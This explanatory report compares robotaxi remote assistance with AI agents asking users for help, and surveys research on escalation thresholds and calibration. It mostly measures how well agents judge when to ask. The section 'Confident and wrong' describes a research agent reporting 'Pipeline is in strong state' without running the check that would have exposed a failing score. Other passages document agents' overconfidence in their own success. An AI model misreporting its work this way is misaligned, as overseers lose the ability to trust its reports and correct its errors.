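# Robotaxi remote assistance as a precedent for AI agents that ask humans for help

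## How driverless cars and AI agents ask people for help

A robotaxi drives itself, with no human driver on board. Its automated driving system, the hardware and software that makes real-time driving decisions and controls the car, handles most of a trip alone. Occasionally the system can't determine how to handle a scene on the road, so it sends a question to a person in an operations centre, who looks at the scene through the car's cameras and sends back an answer. Robotaxi companies call this remote assistance. AI agents that write software or do office work rely on people in a similar way. Partway through a task, an agent may stop to ask its user which database a new project should use, or whether it may delete some files.

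All of these messages are help requests, in which a car or an agent asks a person for information, a choice or approval. The person who answers is the responder. Robotaxis have used this arrangement at large scale on public roads with paying passengers, so their record is an obvious place to look for evidence, though it is less clear how much of it applies to agents.

### Advice and remote driving

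In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked companies that operate driverless vehicles how their remote assistance works. Seven replied, and their letters describe the practice in detail. These are the companies' own accounts, however, and none of the seven disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help.

Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, led the work on an industry definition of remote assistance that a standards consortium published in 2023. As Interiano (2026) summarizes it in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a person elsewhere gives the automated driving system information or advice, and the system alone determines how to carry out the suggestion safely. Remote driving differs in that the person controls the car's steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla also permits remote driving, at low speed and as a last resort.

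Markey had compared the responder's job to an aircraft dispatcher's. Ryan McNamara, head of operations at the robotaxi company Waymo and a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison in Waymo's reply. A dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration, while Waymo's responders do not monitor cars and instead wait for one to send a question. The car therefore has to detect trouble itself.

### One request from a Waymo car

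Suppose a Waymo car approaches a construction site with cones in an odd pattern, and its software cannot tell which lane they close. The example comes from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an explainer for the public, and most of the steps come from McNamara's letter.

According to McNamara's letter, the automated driving system sends a request to a responder when more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed. Software then matches the request with an available responder who is certified for that type of question. Some questions are trivial, such as whether the cabin is clean, and others call for a path around an obstacle, so Waymo certifies its staff task by task and gives each person only the matching tools.

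The responder sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D rendering of what the car perceives, and can rewind the feeds to see what led to the scene. For the cones, the responder only has to say which lane they close. In harder cases, the responder asks the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path for it to consider. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", which includes the time the responder needs to look and think. Little of that time is spent on transmission, as the median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey also asked for the worst case, but Waymo did not give one.

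Meanwhile, the car remains in control of its own driving and keeps trying to answer the question as new information comes in. For example, a truck that hid half the cones may move away. McNamara writes that the cars resolve a "vast majority" of their requests before a responder has answered. A request that the machine cancels because it has resolved it is a withdrawn request, and anyone measuring how much help the cars use has to decide whether to count it.

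When advice arrives, the automated driving system checks it against the current scene and can reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds off on a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, then follows the responder's next suggestion to rejoin the road. The responder returns to what Waymo calls the work assignment pool. In general, a responder pool is a group of people, any of whom can take the next request from any car.

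When no advice helps, the car may stop, and roadside staff may have to retrieve it by hand. A driverless car that cannot continue seeks a stable stopped state, such as being parked at the roadside, called its minimal risk condition.

Requests for help at Motional and May Mobility are closer to asking permission than to asking for a fact. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends its plan to a responder, who approves it or suggests another. May Mobility's responders approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its usual driving behaviour.

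TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 and spent several days at one of its sites. Waymo says the auditors found that its practice fits the industry definition of remote assistance. It does not cite the audit as evidence for its response times or its claim about withdrawn requests, so the only support for those is still the company's own statements.

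### The size of the operation

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 responders on duty worldwide at any given time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Its fleet then had 3,000 vehicles (over 3,000 in McNamara's letter), which drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. There was therefore about one responder on duty for every 43 vehicles, though some vehicles will have been parked or charging. The total number of responders must be larger than 70, because they work in shifts.

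About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. Senator Markey's office, in its report on the companies' replies, calls the overseas work risky and says Waymo is the only major operator that does it. Waymo responds that a US-based team handles the most complex cases, including collisions and contact with the police.

Waymo's fleet has grown since then. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports 4,000 vehicles in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and reports more than half a million paid rides a week. State data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show roughly 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, nearly as many as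 the whole company had reported in February. The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles in those data. Empty cars can encounter confusing traffic cones as easily as full ones, so ride counts understate the driving that might produce a request. Waymo (2026) reported a total of 270 million autonomous miles in late September.

The latest public count of responders seems to be the figure of 70 from February, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff has grown along with the number of cars.

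### What an AI agent asks, and how

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A chatbot replies and waits for the next message, whereas an agent, as Anthropic describes it elsewhere, plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts in a loop until it has finished or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing the receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't have the cap amount, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

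Much of the evidence about agents' questions comes from software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Claude Code makes two kinds of help request, and Anthropic's developer documentation describes how each works.

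An agent asks a clarification question when it lacks information about what the user wants. For example, a user might tell the agent to start a new project without mentioning a database, when several would work and the choice depends on the user's plans. The agent can ask up to four questions at once, each with two to four options. The program in which the agent runs displays the questions and pauses the work until the user picks an option or, if the program allows it, types a different answer. The agent then continues, using the reply. On larger jobs, an agent can hand parts of the task to subagents, which are further copies of the model working in parallel, but subagents cannot ask the user clarification questions.

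In a permission request, the agent asks the user to approve an action it has already chosen. Suppose the agent has created a test file and is about to delete it. The software around the model first checks the delete command against the user's standing rules, which forbid some actions and approve others in advance. If no rule settles the matter, the user sees the command and can approve it as written, edit it first, or approve it along with a rule that lets matching commands skip the prompt in future. The user can also refuse and give a reason, which the agent reads and may use to change its approach. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent needs permission to run commands, edit files and read files outside the folder where it started.

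A clarification question depends on the model recognising that it lacks something, while a permission request can be triggered by a fixed rule, however sure the model is. Robotaxi companies mostly describe their cars as asking for help when a situation is ambiguous, so these requests are closer to clarification questions, although May Mobility's approvals somewhat resemble rule-based permission requests.

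Either way, the agent can wait indefinitely for an answer. Rather than keep the program running overnight, a developer can let it shut down and resume later from the saved session. The responder is normally the user who set the task, but developers can instead connect an outside ticketing or approval system, which would allow a pool of responders like Waymo's.

Anthropic has also studied why Claude Code stops, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns of work. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Other reasons were to gather test results or diagnostic information (21 per cent), clarify vague or incomplete requests (13 per cent), ask for missing passwords or access (12 per cent), and get approval before an action (11 per cent). The shares are approximate because Claude classified the reasons. Much of this list has no counterpart in driving,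 since a Waymo car does not, for example, ask its responder to clarify what kind of trip the passenger wants.

### Six conditions for the precedent to hold

The argument from precedent is roughly that robotaxi companies let cars act alone, have them ask for help when a situation is unclear, and support thousands of them with a few dozen people on duty, so people could supervise large numbers of AI agents in the same way. This follows only if the arrangement works in cars for reasons that also hold for agents. The six conditions here are an editorial choice about how to organize the question, not taken from any company or standard, and someone else might divide it differently.

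1. The machine notices that it needs help. Nobody at Waymo is watching the car, so a car that misreads a scene with full confidence sends no request. An agent that misreads its instructions can go wrong in the same way. Two terms are useful here. The escalation threshold is the estimated chance of being right below which a system asks instead of acting. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Without calibration, even a cautious threshold lets confident mistakes through.

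2. A person can answer from what the screen shows. Video of a street and some experience of driving go a long way with a row of cones. An agent's question may turn on an hour of earlier work that the user has not followed.

3. The answer is good, or the machine can reject a bad one. Waymo relies on both, with certified staff and a car that is meant to refuse an unsafe path. A coding agent's user may approve a command without understanding it, and the command then runs.

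4. The machine can wait without harm. A car can pull over, provided there is somewhere to do it. A coding agent can usually just pause, but one that pauses halfway through changing a live system may leave it in a worse state than if it had never begun.

5. A responder is free in time. How many people this takes depends on the request rate, which is the number of help requests per unit of work (per mile, per trip or per task), and on the handling time, which is how long a responder spends on each. An average can mislead, because requests sometimes come in a surge: many arrive together when many machines meet the same condition. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped and piled up at intersections, as Futurism reported.

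6. The operator has reason to keep the machine asking. Each request costs wages or a user's attention. Waymo presents its falling request rate as a sign of better driving, and Anthropic has found that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. A rate can fall because the machine has become more capable, or because someone has set it to ask less, and the rate alone does not tell the two apart.

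## Deciding whether to ask

A car or an agent needs a rule for deciding whether to ask for help or act on its own. The usual approach is to compare the expected loss from each choice, which gives a formula for the escalation threshold. The formula is easy to apply if a system has a good estimate of its own chance of being right, but most of the 2026 research on agents suggests that they don't have one.

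### The basic threshold

Suppose a system has settled on an action, and the chance that the action is right is p. Asking a person costs c_l, mostly the person's time. Acting costs nothing if the action is right and c_w if it is wrong, so its average cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Asking is cheaper when c_l is below that figure, and rearranging gives the rule:

> ask when p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a question, the confidence an agent needs to act without asking is 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. At a ratio of two it is 50 per cent, and at fifty it is 98 per cent. An agent should therefore ask far more readily before it deletes customer records than before it names a variable.

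The idea dates from at least 1970, when Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer at a fixed cost, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply it to language models and prove that, for a perfectly calibrated system, this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other. They also prove that a constant bias in either direction in the system's estimates raises the cost. A system that overstates its chances of being right by 10 percentage points behaves as if its threshold were 10 points lower. At a cost ratio of 4, it will go ahead with an action that has a 66 per cent chance of being right, although the expected cost of acting is then 1.36 times the cost of asking.

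### A responder who can be slow or wrong

The basic rule assumes that the person is always right and answers at once. Let h be the chance that the responder's answer is right, and let d be the cost of waiting for it. Asking now costs c_l + d, plus (1 − h) × c_w for the occasions when the answer is wrong. Comparing that with (1 − p) × c_w gives:

> ask when p < h − (c_l + d)/c_w

This report adds the extended formula to compare cars with agents; the formula does not appear in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's paper. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form for a small language model that can hand a problem to a larger one.

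For example, suppose a wrong action carries a penalty of 100 and a question carries a penalty of 5. With a perfect, instant responder, the system should ask if its probability of being right is below 0.95. If the responder is right 90 per cent of the time and the delay adds a penalty of 10, that threshold falls to 0.9 − 0.15, or 0.75. A system that is 85 per cent likely to be right has an average penalty of 15 if it acts alone. It should therefore ask the perfect responder, for a penalty of 5, but not the slower, fallible one, for an average penalty of 25 (5 for the question, 10 for the delay and 10 for the risk of a wrong answer). If the delay penalty reached 85, asking that responder would never be worthwhile, however uncertain the system was.

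The delay term varies a lot, both between cars and agents and within each group. A car that can keep driving while it waits loses almost nothing, but one stopped across a junction holds up traffic. A coding agent may wait a few seconds, or overnight if the user has gone home. Queues add to the delay for both cars and agents.

Waymo's practice of sending a request even when the car could confidently proceed makes sense under this formula. If asking takes little effort and waiting does almost no harm, the threshold is just below h, so a car that is likely to be right should still ask a responder who is more likely to be right. This is an inference, because Waymo's public accounts describe in words, without numbers, when its cars ask. Outsiders therefore can't tell what threshold the software uses, if any, or how well calibrated it is.

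A machine can often gather more evidence before it decides whether to ask, and neither formula accounts for this. In Shaikh's method, Bayesian self-escalation, the small model updates its estimated chance of success as it writes its answer, using evidence such as how evenly its predictions are spread over possible next words. It hands over if the estimate drops below a threshold for that point in the work. His simulation uses the same values as the example above, with h at 0.9 and handing over counted as 15 per cent as bad as an error, so the threshold at the final step is again 0.75. At earlier steps the best threshold was only 0.02 to 0.08, because looking further had almost no downside and might settle the matter. A simpler policy that left out the value of further evidence handed over 68 per cent of the problems, against 40 per cent for the best policy, and produced slightly fewer right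 answers (93.4 per cent against 96.0).

Waiting for more evidence is a bad idea if the next step is hard to undo. Lin and colleagues point out that help is worth most before an irreversible action and may be worth little afterwards, so two agents with the same chance of failure can have very different reasons to ask. Waymo's cars partly avoid this problem because they keep monitoring the scene while a request is open and can withdraw it, whereas in Shaikh's model handing over is final.

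### Whether the person would do better

In research on learning to defer, engineers train a system together with its rule for handing cases to an expert. Lin and colleagues propose that the system hand over a case when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from making the query. Under this rule, uncertainty alone isn't enough reason to ask. A car that can't tell what lies beyond thick fog gains little from a responder who sees the same fog through the car's cameras. But an agent that is 90 per cent sure which of two layouts a user wants may still benefit from asking, because the user is right about that almost by definition.

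The value of h should be the responder's success rate on the cases that reach them, which are probably harder than average. Shaikh ran a small test with 257 programming problems in which the responder was a larger model, not a person. The small model solved 62.3 per cent of the problems and the larger one 80.9 per cent. But of the 97 problems that the small model failed, the larger one solved only 54, or 56 per cent. Using 81 per cent for h would therefore have overstated the benefit of asking. Human responders may show the same pattern, since a street scene that confuses the software can confuse a person too.

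An agent can also be unsure in two different ways, about what the user wants or about how to do it. The user can usually settle the first kind of doubt but often not the second, and Lin and colleagues warn that asking about facts the user may not know wastes the user's patience. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore estimate the two separately. A single value of p combines them, so an agent that relies on it will sometimes ask its user to fix a problem that only a better programmer could fix.

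### The thresholds of eight language models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied what thresholds language models follow when nobody sets one. They asked eight models from four families to make yes-or-no predictions about real human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. Because the accuracy given in the hints varied, the researchers could fit a line to each model's escalation rate and find the accuracy at which it escalated half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

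The thresholds ran from about 53 per cent, for GPT-5-mini, to over 100 per cent. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5-mini, was at 91 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B was at 56 per cent and a much larger Qwen model at 81. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100 per cent, which means that the fitted line never fell to one half. Both tended to escalate even when the hint put their accuracy close to 100 per cent. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold, so a company that swaps one model for another may get a very different number of questions even if it changes nothing else.

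The study also included one set of questions about driverless cars, all of them moral dilemmas about whom to save in an unavoidable crash. The six models that answered them escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of the time. Those rates are reasonable for moral dilemmas, but they are little help in predicting how often the models would escalate routine driving problems such as traffic cones.

The researchers then removed the hints, so a model's escalation rate depended on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred that estimate from the line they had fitted earlier. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The method is indirect and assumes that removing the hint changes nothing else about the model's choice. Some large errors cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80 per cent, close to its actual accuracy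 of 78 per cent, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one condition with Wikipedia comments.

Overconfidence and a low threshold for acting were largely separate faults, so correcting one would not correct the other. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overrated its accuracy but still escalated most cases, while GPT-5-mini slightly underrated its accuracy in most conditions but acted anyway.

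The researchers then tried to move two models towards the 75 per cent threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table shows the share of cases in which each model's choice matched the formula's result.

| Model | No change | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
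| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs barely helped unless it could also reason about them. When it reasoned without being told the costs, its predictions were more accurate, but it also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall.

Further training worked better than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model then made the right choice almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film ratings, which the training had left out. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84 per cent overall and to between 48 and 68 per cent at a cost ratio of 4, which is not far from chance. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it used an invented accuracy figure, usually between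 75 and 85 per cent.

The training therefore taught the model to apply the formula but not to estimate p. That leaves the harder half of the problem unsolved, because an agent working on someone's code rarely has a trustworthy hint about its accuracy. The eight models are also small or outdated by late-2026 standards, so their thresholds may not apply to current models.

### Confidence over a long task

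An agent on a long task faces this choice many times, and a threshold that looks strict for each step can be lax for the whole task. An agent that asks for help only when it is less than 95 per cent sure will never ask during a 20-step task if it is 96 per cent sure of each step. If its errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, it will finish the task correctly only 44 per cent of the time.

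Even that calculation may be wrong, because errors in one step tend to affect the next. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each have an even chance of success. The task succeeds half the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, and never if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Multiplying the two chances gives 25 per cent in both cases, so an agent can be perfectly calibrated about each step and still be badly wrong about the task.

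Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, instead asked for estimates of the chance of success on a whole task. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test that requires substantial changes to real software. After an agent finished, a second agent running the same model reviewed the code and estimated the chance that it was right. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of its solutions worked. The figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

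If the estimates were all too high by the same amount, a developer could subtract that amount, but calibration alone isn't enough for deciding when to ask. A model that succeeds on 35 per cent of tasks would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every task a 35 per cent chance, yet those estimates wouldn't help it choose which tasks to ask about. It has to give lower estimates to the tasks it fails than to the tasks it completes. In Kaddour and colleagues' results, the estimates for the two groups overlapped almost completely.

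Drops in confidence during the work were no more useful. The researchers collected confidence estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Confidence fell in 71 per cent of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's, but it fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would interrupt its user about equally often in both.

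Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate did help. The share of failed tasks that it rated at 70 per cent or higher fell from 72 to 45 per cent, though the cost of a review more than doubled, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, which a simple statistical correction could have done. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, but with 100 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

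More capable models don't seem to be reliably better at judging their chances of success. Lin and colleagues had two models answer the same 300 questions by searching for information, and estimate at every step their chance of getting the final answer right. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72 per cent correctly, against 66 per cent for an open model from 2024, Qwen2.5-32B, but its estimates were about twice as far from its actual results. Both were overconfident late in a run, when a warning would matter most, though too few of Gemini's runs lasted that long to measure the size of the effect reliably. Agents that analyse data have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent's confidence in a conclusion had a correlation of 0.34 with the results of repeated analyses when the data contained a real pattern, and 0.18 when it didn't.

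### Coding agents that ask or assume

A coding agent may not need a good estimate of its overall chance of success if it can spot what its instructions leave out. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?*, using a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, with important details removed from the instructions. A single agent that both wrote the code and decided when to ask completed 61.2 per cent of the tasks. When a separate agent watched for missing information, the figure rose to 69.4 per cent. Both arrangements used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gain came from splitting the job.

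*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article, reports more detail from a June revision of the paper. The agent completed 54.8 per cent of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 70.4 per cent when it had full instructions. Asking questions closed nearly all of that gap. The two-agent system asked on 69 per cent of tasks, with about three questions on each. On the tasks where it didn't ask, it completed 77 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the agent that couldn't ask. On the rest it completed 66 per cent, and the article's figures imply that the agent that couldn't ask completed only about 44 per cent of them, so the system chose fairly well when to ask. Kimi K2.6, another model, reached the same overall score but averaged almost nine questions per task, which a real user might not tolerate.

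The first abstract of *Ask or Assume?* described the system's uncertainty as well calibrated. The revised abstract refers instead to well-calibrated information-seeking behaviour, which fits the results better because a system can ask on the right tasks without having the accurate probabilities that the formulas require.

The method has done less well elsewhere. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete task came with a list of questions the agent should ask. On average, the method asked 24 per cent of the listed questions, and only a third of the questions it asked were on the list. With a plain prompt, 59 per cent of GPT-5.5's questions were on the list, but it asked only 15 per cent of the listed questions. These scores measure the questions asked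 rather than the tasks finished, and an agent that doesn't ask may still guess correctly, so they don't directly contradict Edwards and Schuster. They suggest, though, that good results with one model and one set of tasks may not transfer to others.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made guessing much harder. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of a set of software and database tasks, mostly ones an agent would find missing only after it had started work. The agent could ask a simulated human, a language model that gave out a missing piece only if the agent asked about it specifically. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39 per cent when it had to work out for itself what to ask. On the software tasks its score fell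 from 69 to 9 per cent. GPT-5.3-Codex found just 14 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks and usually went straight to writing code.

The drops are this large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass a task, and ordinary work is less strict. The tests also ran the models in a fairly basic agent program. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, has since written that the ability to ask at the right time is now a property of the whole agent system, not just the model. This is consistent with the gain Edwards and Schuster got from adding a second agent.

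Fang and colleagues' method tests whether the answer to a question would change what the software does, rather than asking the model how sure it is. The model lists possible questions, gives two plausible answers to each, and writes three programs for each answer. The method runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question if the two sets consistently produce different outputs on at least one input. It then puts up to five of the remaining questions to the user. It asked 38 per cent of the necessary questions, and 45 per cent of the questions it asked were necessary, both better than the alternatives. When simply told to keep listing possible questions, the models came up with most of the necessary ones within about four rounds, so they could often think of the right question but not tell that it was the one to ask.

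### Confident and wrong

The hardest case is a system that is wrong and has no sign that it is. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, describes an agent that reported "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline to beat was 3,395. The agent had not run the comparison that would have exposed the problem.

Changing the confidence threshold for asking doesn't help when a model is equally confident in its right and wrong actions. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro estimated before starting its tasks that it had an average success chance of 99 per cent, but it succeeded on only 22 per cent of them. If it asked for help whenever its estimate fell below 95 per cent, it would still attempt most of the tasks it failed without asking. A threshold high enough to catch those failures would also stop nearly all the successes.

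In his simulation, Shaikh altered some of the problems that the small model would get wrong so that they produced the same signals as problems it would get right. As the altered share of these failures rose from zero to 30 per cent, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, and the share of problems the model handed over fell from 47 to 37 per cent. A fleet or a coding agent that asks for help less often may therefore be getting worse at detecting its mistakes, even if nobody has changed its settings.

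Any remedy has to use evidence other than the system's own confidence, such as the results of running the code or the findings of a reviewer told to look for bugs. Shaikh suggests checking whether different models agree, but Kaddour and colleagues' results cast doubt on that, because models can agree by making the same mistakes. Their three models made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87 per cent of cases, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

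Another way around the problem is to have a fixed rule trigger permission requests. The rule depends only on c_w in the formula, not on p. It will catch an agent that is about to delete the wrong database, but it won't catch one that has misunderstood what a report is for and writes forty pages of it, because no single command looks dangerous.

Robotaxi data have the same gap. Waymo's statements about response times and withdrawn requests cover only the requests its cars sent, so they don't show how often a car should have asked for help but didn't. Finding those cases would take other evidence, such as crash reports or a review of ordinary drives in which the car sent no request.

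## Driving questions compared with open-ended questions

A robotaxi company can send each request for help to whichever responder is free only because that person can usually answer without knowing the passenger or the trip. A question from a car or an agent is easy to hand to a stranger if a trained person seeing it for the first time can answer it quickly and correctly from what is on the screen.

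### What makes a question easy for a stranger

Most requests that robotaxi companies describe fit this definition. Interiano gives the example of a truck that encounters an unusual road closure. Waymo's responders check whether a cabin is clean and suggest paths around obstacles.

The questions agents ask can look just as simple. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working for the same person. The first is preparing a report of each day's sales and needs to know which time zone sets the start and end of the day. The second is writing an online checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Agents also ask users to choose between two designs, and a choice between approaches is the most common reason Anthropic recorded for Claude Code stopping.

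The table compares one driving question with one agent question on six properties that affect how easily a stranger can answer.

| Property | Which path around this obstacle? | Can a coupon and a loyalty discount be combined? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | A few paths, or wait | Yes, no, or yes with a limit |
| Context to absorb | Recent video and a 3D view of the scene | The shop's pricing rules and perhaps its contracts |
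| Where the facts are | In view of the cameras | In company records, or in one person's head |
| Who can answer | Anyone certified for this type of request | Someone who knows or sets the shop's policy |
| When the result shows | Usually within a minute | Perhaps weeks later, in the accounts |
| What the machine can check | Whether the path is clear | Whether the code follows the rule, but not whether the rule is right |

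The number of possible answers matters less than one might expect. A car could take many slightly different paths around a parked lorry, and a stranger can pick a sensible one. The coupon question is close to yes-or-no, but a stranger could only guess at the answer, and the agent would have no way to tell that guess from a real answer.

The time-zone question has a similar problem. If the responder picks the wrong zone, the report will run without errors but put some late-evening sales on the wrong day. People may not notice until the totals disagree with another report. Choosing between two designs is even harder, because the responder has to understand both and know what the project will need later, and the drawbacks of the wrong one may take months to appear.

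According to McNamara, Waymo trains its responders on recordings of real events, then assesses their work for correctness and handling time. Waymo can only assess correctness if a supervisor can say what the right answer was. Whether a cabin is clean is partly a matter of taste, but Waymo can set a standard and teach it to responders. A training course could not teach them how every user of a coding agent would like their software designed.

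The mix of driving questions also changes as the cars improve. Motional reports in its letter that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Motional does not break down the other 94 per cent or give the total number of requests. However, as cars learn to handle the simplest questions themselves, the questions left for responders will be harder on average, so driving questions may not stay as easy as they are today.

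### Facts, preferences and authority

A car or agent that asks for help may lack a fact about the world, a preference of its principal (the person or organisation it acts for), or the authority to do something. A hired responder can supply some of these much more easily than others.

Whether a road is closed is a fact about the world, and anyone who can see the road can help. The facts an agent needs are more often in records. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent that is buying supplies needs to know the longest delivery time its manager would accept, which may or may not appear in earlier orders. The agent can search for it before or instead of asking. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

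> q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p and α are both 0.5, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. After two failures, the next search has only a 10 per cent chance, and the chance that the records contain the answer has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent. A failed search is therefore evidence that only the manager knows the answer, and that a hired responder with access to the same records would not find it either. The formula assumes that the agent has good estimates of p and α, which may be hard to get.

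Preferences are harder for a stranger to supply because they belong to one person, who may not have worked them out yet. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, give the example of judging essays by "originality", which could mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. They point out that there is no correct answer to check such a preference against. People may also discover what they meant only after seeing how a system applied their description, and may then change their minds. A hired responder could predict what the principal wants, or look it up if the principal has written it down, but otherwise has to pass the question on.

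A machine may also have all the facts but lack the authority to act. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) describes a system for a car that can get past a blocked lane only by breaking one of its usual rules, for example by crossing a solid line or driving on a pavement. The car works out the possible paths and remains responsible for safety. The remote operator chooses a path and takes responsibility for whether breaking the rule is legal.

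A hired responder can do this because the company has given them that role. A responder for an AI agent could likewise approve a purchase or the deletion of files if the principal had delegated that power, preferably with a limit. Without that delegation, the responder's approval would get the agent past the prompt but would not mean that anyone entitled to decide had agreed.

Researchers who study agents often classify missing information by its role in the task instead. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing details from test tasks, uses four categories: the goal, the constraints on the work, the inputs such as files and data sources, and the context, such as business jargon. One example is "Send the report to the team", which does not identify the team. Missing inputs and context are often facts that a colleague with access to the records could find. A missing goal is usually a preference,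 and a missing constraint can be a preference or a limit on the agent's authority. The categories overlap, but they help in interpreting the experiments because answers to some kinds of question are more useful than others.

### How much a good answer helps

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how asking questions affects software repair. They had GPT-5 rewrite real reports of software problems with some details left out. One model then asked questions about each incomplete report before a separate coding agent began work. GPT-5 also played the user and answered from the full report. The table gives the results on 250 tasks.

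| Source of the questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| No questions, full report | 0 | 41.6% |

By asking questions, the trained model recovered three-quarters of the loss caused by the missing details. It led GPT-5 by only three tasks, so the more important result is that it did about as well while asking two fewer questions per task.

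Even so, only about 37 per cent of each model's questions asked for something that was in the full report but not the short one. The researchers treat the full report as a stand-in for what a user knows, but a real user could know more or less. A hired responder would probably know less, since they would not have seen the problem happen.

The questions users could answer tended to be about things they could see or do. They could answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the optimal version?" For a report about stray spaces in a PDF, the trained model asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or had been added by the typesetting software, which most users would not know. A screenshot gives the agent roughly what a camera feed gives a Waymo responder, except that the user supplies the image and the agent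 interprets it.

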